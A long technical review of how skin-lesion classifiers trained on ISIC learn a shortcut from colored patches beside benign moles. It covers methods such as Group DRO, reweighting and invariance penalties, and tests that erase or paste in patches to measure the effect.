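The only useful way to make patch and diagnosis independent by reweighting or subsampling is to remove every image with a patch. Independence requires $Q(m, \text{patch}) = Q(m)\,Q(\text{patch})$, and the left side is zero, so either no malignant images or no patches can remain. Discarding all 7,420 images with patches removes 43% of the training images and leaves 9,905, from which the classifier cannot learn the shortcut. It would also remove most of the children's study, along with its cameras, lighting and young skin. The classifier would then have no training on patches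 when it is used in the clinic, and might ignore a patch or treat it as abnormal pigment. The discarded mole images could still be used to measure how often a patch causes a false alarm.

Last-layer retraining refits only the final linear layer of a trained network, using data with balanced groups. It is based on the idea that ordinary training often produces good features but combines them badly, and Jo and colleagues cite evidence for this. On ISIC, the retrained layer is the small model from above with more features. If one of those features responds only to patches, its coefficient can move only toward "benign". The method therefore still needs melanomas with patches, but it could be a good use for a small collection of them, because retraining one layer takes far fewer images than training a whole network.

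Some methods look for rare groups among a classifier's mistakes instead of using group labels. Just Train Twice trains a classifier once, collects the images it got wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. Zhu and colleagues build on the same idea. On Waterbirds, the mistakes include many of the birds on unusual backgrounds. On ISIC, they would include missed melanomas without patches, which are worth learning from, but a classifier cannot misclassify an image that is not in the dataset. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) notes that groups can be entirely absent from training, and lists Just Train Twice among the methods that need examples contradicting the shortcut.

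### Invariance penalties

Another family of methods treats images with and without patches as two environments and penalizes a network for behaving differently between them. Goel and colleagues distinguish two conditions that such penalties are meant to enforce. Let $\phi(X)$ be the network's features, $Y$ the diagnosis and $Z$ the patch status.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims for $(Y \mid \phi(X)) \perp Z$, so that a given set of features implies the same probability of malignancy in both environments. This fails when one environment contains only benign images. Suppose 30% of lesions with a certain irregular border are malignant in images without patches, and 0% are in images with patches. The border is a genuine medical sign, but it violates the condition. If the features also include patch status, no combination of features occurs in both environments, so there is nothing to compare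 and the condition holds automatically. The condition therefore rules out using the border alone but allows the features that $h^*$ uses.

The usual form of the penalty behaves the same way. It is the square of the rate at which the loss in an environment changes when the classifier's log-odds are rescaled. If the classifier gave every mole with a patch a 27% probability of malignancy, the penalty in that environment would be 0.072. At 0.7% it would be 0.001, so greater confidence in the shortcut would reduce the penalty.

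The other condition is $(\phi(X) \perp Z) \mid Y$, which requires the features to have the same distribution with and without a patch within each class. To enforce it, one trains an auxiliary network to predict patch status from the features, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. All malignant images have the same patch status, so the condition does not constrain the features in that class. The benign class has thousands of images with patches and thousands without, so the condition does discourage the shortcut there. In the invented example, $h^*$ outputs "benign" for all moles with patches but for only 88% of those without, and an auxiliary network could use that difference to predict patch status.

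This approach can therefore make some use of the existing images. It assumes that a network that no longer detects patches beside moles will not detect them beside melanomas either. That seems plausible, but no image in the dataset can confirm it. The approach also carries a risk specific to ISIC, where most of the moles with patches probably belong to children. Making the features of these moles match those of other moles may remove real medical differences along with the patch.

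Goel and colleagues tested both penalties on classifying handwritten digits as even or odd, with zigzag lines as the artifact and images in all four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for ERM, 69.3% for IRM, 72.9% for the class-conditional penalty and 93.3% for Group DRO. The class-conditional penalty did not reduce the dependence between predictions and zigzags that it targets. Their estimated mutual information was 0.69 for both penalties, against 0.67 for ERM, and 0.69 is about the maximum possible with two equally common subgroups. Goel and colleagues show that this kind of training minimizes only a lower bound on the mutual information, so the true value can stay high.

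They propose a stricter condition based on what they call coupled sets. A coupled set contains an image and its counterparts in every other subgroup of its class, identical except for the artifact. The classifier should give the same output for every image in the set. On ISIC they divide only the benign class into subgroups, so the coupled set of a malignant image contains just that image, and their theoretical guarantee places no constraint on melanomas with patches.

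### Where the missing information could come from

New photographs of melanomas with patches would be the most direct remedy, since $h^*$ would misclassify all of them. They would have to come from a source where such images occur, or a clinic could create them by placing a colored marker beside some suspicious lesions before excising the lesions.

Edited images are easier to obtain. Surner and colleagues use pairs of images that differ only in the artifact, often amounting to less than 3% of the training data. Each training step first adjusts the network to bring its internal representations of the two images closer together, then takes an ordinary step on the labeled data. If too many pairs still receive two different classifications, the method shrinks the ordinary step relative to the correction. With the invented error rates from above, pasting a patch onto a melanoma would change the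 output of $h^*$ in 80% of cases, compared with 12% for a mole, so pairs made from melanomas would expose the shortcut much more clearly. Whoever edits the image supplies the missing information by asserting that the diagnosis stays the same, and the pasted patch has to resemble a real one closely enough for what the network learns to apply to real patches.

Training can also impose a rule directly, for instance that the pixels inside a patch must not influence the output. This requires an outline of each patch but no new photographs, because one can enforce the rule on the benign images. The rule covers only what is inside the outline, so a network could satisfy it perfectly and still identify the children's study by its lighting.

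Unlabeled images of lesions with patches would show what kinds of lesion occur beside patches, but without a diagnosis none of them contradicts $h^*$. They become informative when combined with another fact. For example, if a clinic knew from its pathology records that 10% of its lesions with patches were malignant, a classifier that called all of them benign would have to be wrong on some images, though nobody could say which.

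The remaining option is to assume something about how class and artifact combine. For example, if a patch shifts a network's features by the same amount beside a melanoma as beside a mole, the three filled groups determine the fourth. Testing that assumption directly would again require real melanomas with patches.

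## Groups with only a few images: theory and experiments

Suppose a clinic adds five photographs of melanomas with patches to Goel and colleagues' training images. The fourth group now has images, so the formula for the group-balanced weight no longer divides by zero.

| Group | Images | Weight of each image |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 8,062 | 0.54 |
| Benign, patch | 7,420 | 0.58 |
| Malignant, no patch | 1,843 | 2.35 |
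| Malignant, patch | 5 | 867 |

Each new photograph counts as much as about 1,600 photographs of moles without patches. If one of the five has the wrong diagnosis, that mistake carries 5% of the total weight.

Five images are enough to change which classifier the training objectives favor. This table again includes the classifier $h$ and its variant $h^*$, which outputs "benign" whenever it detects a patch. The third classifier also follows the patch rule, except on the five new photographs, which it has memorized and labels correctly. The error rates are again invented.

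| | $h$ | $h^*$ | $h^*$ with five images memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Benign, patch | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Malignant, no patch | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Malignant, patch (the five training images) | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Average over all training images | 11.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Equal average of the groups | 15% | 33% | 8% |
| Worst group | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Malignant, patch (new images) | 22% | 100% | about 100% |

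ERM still favors $h^*$ over $h$, because five errors hardly affect an average over 17,330 images. Reweighting and Group DRO now favor $h$, which they could not do while the group was empty. However, reweighting favors the memorizing classifier over both $h$ and $h^*$, and Group DRO ranks it equal to $h$. In the clinic, the memorizing classifier would miss nearly every melanoma with a patch. The five images therefore help only if the network learns something general from them.

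### How many test images a group needs

The same five photographs would be of little use as a test set. If a classifier's true error rate on a group is $e$, it gets $k$ independent images all right with probability $(1-e)^k$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Test images, all correct | Highest compatible error rate |
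|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A classifier that correctly identifies all five test images of melanomas with patches could still miss almost half of all such melanomas. Showing that its error rate is below 5% takes 59 images with no mistakes, or 93 with one mistake. Several photographs of the same lesion, or of lesions from one clinic with one type of patch, provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

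Small validation groups can also make choosing training settings by worst-group accuracy largely a matter of luck. If two versions of a classifier have true accuracies of 60% and 80% on a group, and their mistakes are independent, the worse version would match or beat the better one about 36% of the time when each is tested on five images.

### Why upweighting loses its effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, using 17 weightings of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test images a network labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relationship remained. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed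 only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is based on majority votes of nine networks, which makes agreement somewhat easier. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model that they trained to recognize paraphrases.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Once a network classifies an image correctly, with log-odds $z$ in favor of the right class, the log loss is approximately $e^{-z}$. A weight $w$ changes this to

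$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

so a weight of 867 has the same effect on the loss as lowering the log-odds by $\ln 867 \approx 6.8$. This is a big difference when the log-odds are around 5. But a network that classifies every training image correctly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its parameters, which increases all the log-odds. By the time they reach 1,000, a shift of 6.8 is less than 1%.

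Earlier theory had shown that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. That boundary depends on where the images lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading effect of the weights, based on margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

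Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, each with thousands of images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied small groups directly in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained models of different sizes with group-balanced weights and measured error on the worst group. Only the large models in this table fit every training image.

| Data | Small model | Large models |
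|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error, in contrast, was lower for the large models. On the real images, the large models had their highest test error rates in the smallest groups, even though they had classified every training image in those groups correctly. They had memorized the rare images and relied on the shortcut for the rest.

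The small models had too few parameters to memorize the exceptions, so they could reduce the heavily weighted loss on the rare groups only by using features that also worked there. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise in the simulation, the large models did best on the worst group. Larger models were also no longer worse when all groups were the same size.

Their explanation is that training tends toward solutions that require memorizing fewer images. In the invented example, a network that judges only the lesion, like $h$, gets 8% of the moles with patches wrong and would have to memorize about 594 of them. A network that uses the patch would have to memorize only the five melanomas with patches. Both would also have to memorize the same 1,336 or so difficult images without patches. The shortcut therefore requires much less memorization, and weighting the five melanomas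 more heavily does not change how many images each network has to memorize.

### Regularization, early stopping and subsampling

A strong penalty on large parameters keeps the log-odds from growing without limit, so the weights continue to matter. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, such a penalty restored part of their effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit the size of the parameters, did not. However, the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the two together. Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger penalties reduced the worst-group error of large models but raised their average error.

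Early stopping ends training while the weights still have an effect. In a ten-class experiment by Byrd and Lipton, weighting at first improved accuracy on a test set with shifted class proportions, but the benefit wore off with further training. A validation group of five images, however, is a poor basis for choosing when to stop.

A different weakness is that a network's loss on a few training images tends to be lower than its loss on new images from the same group. The expected gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group, so Group DRO adds an adjustment of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, the adjustment is 0.89 for the five melanomas with patches, 0.05 for the other melanomas and 0.02 for each benign group. The five therefore have a higher adjusted loss than the other melanomas until their unadjusted loss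 is 0.85 lower.

In a strongly regularized network, this adjustment shifts training toward the small group. If the network has already memorized the five images, their gradients are close to zero, so the adjustment has almost no effect.

Subsampling discards images from the larger groups, which removes the incentive to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues report that a large model trained on a subsample of less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it. But balancing all four ISIC groups at five images each would leave 20 images out of 17,330, far too few to learn what a melanoma looks like.

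A less drastic version would keep all images without patches and discard only moles with patches. If 22 of those moles were kept, patch and diagnosis would be nearly independent, because 5 of the 27 images with patches would be malignant, almost the same proportion as the 1,843 of 9,905 without patches. The network would be trained on very few images with patches, but associating patches with benign lesions would not improve its predictions. Nobody appears to have tested this on ISIC.

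### When the few images are unrepresentative

Regularization cannot help if the five melanomas differ from those the classifier is later used on. For example, they might all come from one clinic that uses blue patches. The hierarchical method of Jo and colleagues allows for this by moving the network's internal representation of each training image a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. It then uses the shifted representations to update the group weights and parameters as Group DRO does. The permitted distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it would be about 40 times as large for the five melanomas as for the moles without patches.

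They tested this on datasets in which they had deliberately made the rare training group unlike the rare test group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Rare group in training | Rare group in the test | Group DRO | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright digits | Digits rotated by 90° | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterfowl on land | Seabirds on land | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Blond men without glasses | Blond men with glasses | 59.8 | 72.1 |

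The result for blond men is the most worrying for anyone whose dataset has a small group. Group DRO reached 89.3% on the original CelebA data, so a difference as minor as glasses lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points. The hierarchical method fell 18 points, from 90.4% to 72.1%. On the digits, the hierarchical method's improvement over Group DRO is smaller than the standard deviation of Group DRO's three runs, which was 8.2. On the original datasets, the two methods differed by about one point or less.

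The rare groups in these benchmarks make up a small share of the data, but they still contain many more than five images. For a group of five, the permitted distance would have to be large, and some of the altered representations might no longer correspond to any plausible melanoma.

### Small and empty groups in the same study

Goel and colleagues trained ERM and Group DRO on three datasets with small groups and on ISIC, where one group is empty, so their study is useful for examining the effect of group size. The accuracies are percentages for the worst group with test images, averaged over three runs.

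| Dataset | Training images in the rare groups | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, with some images removed | 1,387 and 4,054 | 62.22 | 82.20 |
| Handwritten digits with zigzags | 100 and 100 | 71.47 | 93.31 |
| Waterbirds | 56 and 184 | 72.71 | 83.81 |
| ISIC | 0 | 65.59 | 64.97 |

Group DRO improved the worst group by 11 to 22 points on datasets where every group had images, but it made no difference on ISIC, where one group is empty. The empty group does not explain this result, because the ISIC figures cover only the three filled groups, and the worst of these, malignant without a patch, has plenty of images. Memorization might explain it, since Goel and colleagues set the group adjustment to zero on ISIC, whereas it was 1 or 3 on the other datasets.

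The ISIC result is also imprecise. A difference of 0.62 points is one or two of the 239 malignant test images, and the standard deviation across runs was 1.17 points for ERM and 3.15 for Group DRO. (An appendix table labels the same figures as validation results, and the validation set has only 204 malignant images.) The rule for choosing the training settings mattered much more than the method. When Goel and colleagues chose the settings by AUROC instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 52.93% for ERM and 51.23% for Group DRO.

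The large gain on the digits needs caution too. ERM recognized only 75% of odd digits with zigzags, while Group DRO recognized 97%. That group had 9,900 training images, so a lack of images can't have been the problem. The selected ERM model's parameter penalty was 100 times as strong as the selected Group DRO model's, which may account for part of the difference. The digit classifier was also a small network trained from scratch, while the other three datasets used a large network already trained on ordinary photographs. These four rows therefore do not show how the benefit of Group DRO changes as a group shrinks from 100 images to none.

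### Trap sets and the first debiasing experiments

Bissoto and colleagues built a harder test for skin lesions in 2020, using the seven artifacts they had labeled by hand. They divided the images so that the correlations between artifacts and diagnosis were strong in the training set and reversed in the test set. For example, if rulers appear mostly with melanomas in training, they appear mostly with benign lesions in the test. They call this a trap set, because a classifier that has learned the artifacts will do badly on it.

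Bissoto and colleagues then tried Learning Not To Learn, which trains seven auxiliary classifiers to predict the artifacts from a shared part of the network and, like the class-conditional penalty, changes the shared features to make those predictions fail. For comparison, they also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The table gives AUROC in percent for the one network architecture on which they tried all three approaches. The two Atlas columns use the dermoscopic images and ordinary clinical photographs from the teaching collection described earlier.

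| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Background replaced | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| Learning Not To Learn | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |

Ordinary training did worse than guessing on the trap test, so the network had learned the artifacts. Learning Not To Learn raised the result only to about what guessing would give. It did somewhat better on the Atlas images. Replacing the background helped most on the trap test. Adding training images, using deeper artifact classifiers and dividing the network differently did not improve the results further.

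The method is designed to remove all information about an artifact from the features, including information that comes from the diagnosis itself. This weakness is especially relevant to patches because, when only benign images show them, a feature that identified melanomas perfectly would also help to predict patches, and the method would penalize it.

### Group DRO with 256 possible groups

Two years later, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, applied Group DRO to the same problem, using 12,360 training images from ISIC 2019. They put two images in the same group if they had the same diagnosis and the same set of artifacts. With seven artifacts and two diagnoses, there were $2^7 \times 2 = 256$ possible groups. Just over 90 of these contained training images, and Group DRO used only those.

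Even if the images were spread evenly over all 256 groups, each group would have only 48, fewer than the smallest group in Waterbirds. Real artifacts are spread very unevenly. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found rulers in 20.3% of ISIC 2019 images. If rulers, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners occurred independently at the rates they report, and 20% of the images were malignant, about 35 malignant training images would show all four. If a fifth artifact appeared in 2% of images, the expected number with all five would be below one. Many of the empty groups are therefore probably empty by chance, unlike the missing group of melanomas with patches in the children's study.

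Small groups are also sensitive to labeling errors. Most of these images had no manual artifact labels, so the team inferred the labels with classifiers trained on the 2018 annotations. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues point out that no expert checked the results. One wrong label has little effect in a group of 1,000 images, but a group of two or three could consist entirely of mislabeled images, and Group DRO may still give it a large weight.

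The 2022 study also made the trap sets adjustable, from a random split to the strongest reversal. At the strongest setting, the AUROC values in percent were:

| Method | Trap test |
|---|---|
| ERM | 58 |
| Representation Self-Challenging | 59 |
| Group DRO | 68 |
| Group DRO with NoiseCrop | 74 |

Representation Self-Challenging suppresses the most predictive features at each training step and needs no groups. NoiseCrop changes only the test images, replacing the background with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame. Group DRO gained 10 points over ERM even though many of its groups were tiny, which is encouraging for settings where groups are small. But NoiseCrop alone raised ERM to more than 72, so an ordinary network had learned useful lesion features and failed to use them when artifacts were visible. Group DRO reached 77 when its settings were chosen with information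 from the test distribution, which is not available in practice.

With little or no reversal, Group DRO did worse than ERM. On images from other sources, Group DRO without NoiseCrop improved on ERM at every level of training bias for PH2, only at high levels for clinical photographs from the Atlas, and at no level for the Atlas's dermoscopic images. Bissoto and colleagues noticed that the improvements occurred mainly where the new images had the same artifacts as the training images, and concluded that the networks had learned to ignore those artifacts without relying more on medically meaningful features. *EPVT* (2023) continued this line of work with a vision transformer that learns separate prompts for different domains and shares information between them. It reports better generalization on four outside datasets and six biased ISIC sets.

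None of the four outside test sets in the 2022 study contains patches. The trap test does, but the correlations at its strongest setting reveal a problem:

| Artifact | Correlation with malignancy, training | Same, test |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.360 | −0.438 |
| Ruler | 0.352 | −0.335 |
| Hair | −0.282 | 0.296 |
| Patch | −0.062 | −0.319 |

The first three correlations change sign between training and test, as intended. Patches are correlated with benign lesions in both sets, and more strongly in the test set. A positive correlation there would require patches to be more common beside malignant lesions than benign ones, which is impossible if there are few or no malignant images with patches. A classifier that treats patches as a sign of a benign lesion would therefore score higher on this test by doing so. The 10-point improvement is evidence about artifacts such as rulers, dark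 corners and hair, which occur with both diagnoses, but it does not show that Group DRO reduced reliance on patches.

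## Tests that add or remove the artifact in trained classifiers

A test set split off at random from the training data has the same empty group, so relying on the patch can only raise a classifier's score on it. Nauta and colleagues used such a test set, made up of 20% of the ISIC images.

Two measures make the effect visible. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a classifier labels malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign. On the full test set, the classifier of Nauta and colleagues had a sensitivity of 0.902 and a specificity of 0.750. Leaving out all images with patches did not change the sensitivity, since no malignant image had one, but it lowered the specificity to 0.537. The figure for the full test set is a mixture of two very different numbers:

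$$0.750 \approx 0.46 \times 0.999 + 0.54 \times 0.537$$

The classifier correctly identified almost all of the 46% of benign lesions that had a patch, but only slightly more than half of the others. At a clinic that never used patches, and whose patients resembled those without patches in the archive, it would raise false alarms on 46% of benign lesions, rather than the 25% measured on the full test set. The shortcut can therefore mislead a buyer about the software's false alarm rate even if no melanoma ever appears beside a patch.

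However, leaving out the patch images also changes which moles are in the test. Nauta and colleagues point out that patches may occur more often in easy images, where the lesion is clearly benign. That is plausible, since most of the patches seem to come from the study of children's moles. To isolate the effect of the patch, one has to add or remove it in images of the same mole.

### Erasing patches and pasting them in

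Nauta and colleagues ran this kind of test on a VGG16, a standard image network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They kept its feature layers fixed and trained only the final layers on ISIC. They then edited the test images and compared the trained classifier's outputs before and after each edit.

To erase a patch, they slightly widened Rieger and colleagues' outline of it and inpainted the area inside. Without the widening, colored pixels left at the edge could lead the inpainting network to paint the patch back in. The network had originally been trained to repair photographs of celebrity faces. They trained it further on skin images without patches, hiding random ellipses near the edge of the picture, so that it would fill holes only with skin.

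To create the missing group, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them onto images of malignant lesions. Some patches landed on the lesion itself. They removed those images by hand, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images. (Using all 492 made no significant difference.)

The researchers counted a lesion as malignant when the classifier gave it a probability of malignancy of at least 0.4. They chose this threshold to catch more cancers, after looking at the probabilities for both classes.

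| Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Benign with patch, original | – | 0.999 |
| The same images, patch erased | – | 0.788 |
| Malignant, original | 0.886 | – |
| The same images, patch pasted in | 0.191 | – |

The classifier recognized about 320 of the 361 malignant lesions in the original images and about 69 with a patch in the image. The difference is 69.5% of all 361 lesions. Nauta and colleagues describe this figure in one place as a share of the lesions the classifier had initially got right, but that share would be about 78%.

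Results like these depend on the threshold, so they also measured how far the probabilities moved. For the set $B$ of malignant test images, the mean absolute deviation is

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\big|P(\text{malignant}\mid x_{+\text{patch}}) - P(\text{malignant}\mid x)\big|$$

where $x_{+\text{patch}}$ is the image $x$ with a patch pasted in. It came to 0.462. Because this average ignores direction, they also counted how often the probability of the correct class fell, which happened for 98.9% of the malignant images. For the erased patches, the average change was 0.268, and the probability of "benign" fell for 99.7% of the images.

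The count of changed diagnoses partly hides the patch's influence. Erasing the patch made the classifier less confident about nearly every mole, but only 21.1% of the moles crossed the threshold, because most had started with a probability of malignancy near zero. For the same reason, a test on benign images alone could suggest that the patch matters only moderately, when the damage is much greater on malignant lesions. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed cancers, but the classifier already raises a false alarm on almost half of the benign lesions without patches.

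Erasing the patches also helps test whether the patch images are easier to classify. Specificity was 46 percentage points higher on patch images than on other benign images, and erasing the patches removed 21 of those points, leaving 25. If the patches had been erased throughout the test set, overall specificity would have been about 0.65, roughly midway between the reported 0.750 and the 0.537 for images without patches. So about half of the inflation in the test score comes from the visible patch. The rest may come from moles that really are easier to classify, as Nauta and colleagues suggest, or from other traits of the children's study, which inpainting doesn't remove.

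### Checking the effect of the editing

Adding or removing a patch also changes the image in other ways, and a classifier might respond to those changes. Nauta and colleagues ran two controls for this.

One control inpainted a random ellipse in test images without patches, to check whether inpainting itself changes the classifier's outputs. For most images, the outputs hardly changed. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559, so inpainting pushes the output slightly toward "benign", whereas erasing a patch pushes it toward "malignant". Inpainting therefore cannot explain the loss of specificity, and the true effect of the patch is, if anything, a little larger than measured.

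For a few images in this control, the predicted probability of malignancy fell by 0.2 or more. In many of them, the ellipse covered part of the lesion. In a small number, it covered ruler markings, which fits the earlier observation that rulers are more common beside malignant lesions. Other cases had no obvious cause.

The other control tested whether the pasted patches caused missed cancers by hiding skin that had helped the classifier recognize them. Nauta and colleagues inpainted exactly the area that each patch had covered, and the large drops in probability did not occur. The missed cancers are therefore due to the patches themselves rather than to the loss of the skin underneath.

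Two explanations remain possible after both controls. An inpainted area blends into its surroundings, but a cut-out patch may have a hard edge, the wrong lighting or no shadow, and the classifier might react to those. Pasting a piece of plain skin with the same outline would test this, because it would have the same kind of edge without the color.

The other explanation is that the classifier reacts to an unfamiliar combination. No training image showed a malignant lesion beside a patch, and networks can behave unpredictably on such images whether or not they have learned a shortcut. As evidence for this, a second classifier that Nauta and colleagues trained on images without patches lost 33 points of sensitivity when they pasted patches in, compared with 70 for the original classifier. The two classifiers differ in other ways, so subtracting 33 from 70 would not isolate the shortcut's effect,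 but the full 70 points cannot safely be attributed to a learned association between patches and benign lesions.

This distinction matters less to a clinic than to a researcher, because a classifier that misses four in five cancers beside a patch is unsafe whatever the reason. But it matters a great deal whether real patches have the same effect as pasted ones, and tests with pasted patches cannot determine that. These tests show how a trained classifier responds when one object is added to an otherwise unchanged picture, which no ordinary test set can show here, but they do not give the error rate on real photographs. They also leave out melanomas photographed in the same way as the moles in the children's study, which even a classifier that ignores patches could miss.

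### Covering the lesion instead of the artifact

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, approached the problem from the other side. They kept the background and took away the lesion, in steps:

1. They blackened the inside of the lesion, leaving its outline.
2. They covered the whole lesion with a black box, which hides the outline but still indicates the size.
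3. They enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, which covers about 70% of the picture.

Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested a new network on each version. Performance fell with each step, but the AUROC stayed above 67% even with the large box. The network scored 50% when the images were completely black, so the strip around the box clearly contains information about the diagnosis. A group of 157 German dermatologists had scored 67% on 100 complete dermoscopic images, but those were different images, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

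The experiment does not identify that information. Nauta and colleagues cite it as showing that classifiers rely on colored patches, but Bissoto and colleagues explicitly left identifying the responsible artifacts to later work. Patches cannot explain the whole result, because it also held for images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which have no patches. Some of the signal might be medical. Lesions too large for the standard box got a bigger one, so the box still revealed the size of the largest lesions, and melanomas tend to be large.

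A more basic difference from the pasting test is that a network that has never seen a lesion has to learn from the background. Its score therefore shows how much the background could contribute, but not how much a classifier trained on complete images uses it. Testing a particular classifier requires editing the images it receives.

### Looking for dependence in unedited images

Erasing and pasting work only for artifacts that one can outline, which rules out features such as a patient's age. The conditional dependence tests of Reimers and colleagues, described earlier, require no image editing. They check whether a classifier's output still varies with a feature among images that share a diagnosis.

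For patches, the feature was patch area, again measured with the outlines of Rieger and colleagues, and the images were the first 10,000 in the archive. By majority vote of the three tests, 22 of 23 classifier outputs varied with patch area. All nine melanoma outputs from networks trained on the 2017 challenge data varied with it in all three tests. These networks followed two prize-winning designs, so the problem extends beyond the one VGG16 that Nauta and colleagues examined.

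The tests establish less about the patch than the vote of 22 to 1 might suggest:

- **Only benign images contribute.** Among malignant images the patch area is always zero, so there is nothing for the output to vary with. The test says nothing directly about the empty group.
- **Significance is not size.** With thousands of images, even a slight dependence is statistically significant. The result would be the same for a classifier that shifts its output by one percentage point and for one that misses most cancers.
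- **The patch stands for its source.** An image without a patch is more likely to come from outside the children's study, so the output could vary with patch area because the classifier responds to age or lighting.

The last problem can make a feature's effect appear to run in the wrong direction. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simple drawings in which one feature, such as a circle, counted against the label. They then examined the model on drawings in which that feature mostly occurred with the label. A measure based only on the correlation between the feature and the model's output gave the correct direction of the effect in 18% of 60 runs, compared with 92% for a measure based on the model's internal gradients. Reimers and colleagues compare only images with the same diagnosis,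 which should prevent the simplest form of this error, but they do not also match images by source.

Their method is therefore most useful for finding candidates, including features that no one can edit. The pasting test can then check the candidates that are visible objects.

### Graded artifacts and the choice of measure

Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, added artifacts in controlled amounts to find out how much a classifier tolerates, whereas a pasted patch is either present or absent. They varied blur, camera motion, red and blue color shifts, brightness and saturation, each controlled by a single number. In early experiments, their networks had learned from the colored disks beside the moles, so the researchers cropped the images by hand around the lesion, removing disks and rulers where possible.

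Blur impaired melanoma diagnosis the most. One network's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.85, 0.74 and 0.62 as the blur increased, while changes in saturation made almost no difference. A curve like this is more informative than a single comparison because developers can use it to decide which images the software should refuse. Researchers could test patches the same way by varying their size, color and distance from the lesion. Nauta and colleagues suggest studying which types of patches cause the largest changes.

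A test for a shortcut should keep the threshold that the clinic would use, as Nauta and colleagues did. Petrie and colleagues instead added each artifact to all test images and reported AUROC, which depends only on how a classifier ranks the images. AUROC works for measuring the effect of blur, which destroys information, but it can miss the effect of a patch. Suppose a patch lowers the log-odds of malignancy by 5, whatever the lesion looks like. Pasting it into every test image, benign or malignant, would not change the ranking or the AUROC, but at a fixed threshold the classifier would miss most of the cancers. Petrie and colleagues' other measure, specificity at a given sensitivity, would not change either, because it lets the threshold move along with the outputs.

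### Searching inside the network

All of these tests require someone to think of the artifact first. *SemanticLens*, a method for labeling the parts of a network, reduces that need somewhat. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) applied it to a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019 images to separate melanoma from everything else, in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*.

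For each neuron, the method collects the images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. A separate model, trained on skin images together with text, converts the crops into lists of numbers that can be compared with phrases such as "band-aid" or "ruler". An attribution method then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron responded to blue band-aids. Neurons of this kind counted strongly toward the non-melanoma class, as did those for reddish skin, while those for rulers counted slightly more toward melanoma.

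These directions match what one would expect from the image counts, in a more recent classifier and a different ISIC release. They don't show how many diagnoses the band-aids change. To measure that, Dreyer and colleagues also used edited images. They cut band-aids and rulers from real test images and laid them over clean ones, and they tinted the skin red.

Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 neurons that they had linked to artifacts, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. In tests on edited images, this reduced the artifacts' effect only slightly. A red tint still lowered the accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Evidently the network also carried information about the artifacts in neurons with other labels or none. A list of suspicious neurons therefore can't replace a pasting test, though it is a good reason to run one.

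### Photographing the same lesion twice

Researchers can avoid the doubts about pasted patches by putting a real object on real skin. Surgical ink offers a precedent. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with a purple or blue pen before a biopsy, so ink tends to accompany suspicious lesions, and a classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of cancer. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) tested a commercially available classifier on the same lesions with and without such markings. Nauta and colleagues cite the study as evidence that skin markings can impair the classification of skin cancer.

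The ink study is useful for the question of patches mostly because of its design. Ink would be expected to make a classifier mistake a harmless mole for cancer, whereas a patch makes it miss a cancer. Ink also appears in images of both harmless moles and cancers, so it does not create the same kind of gap in the training data.

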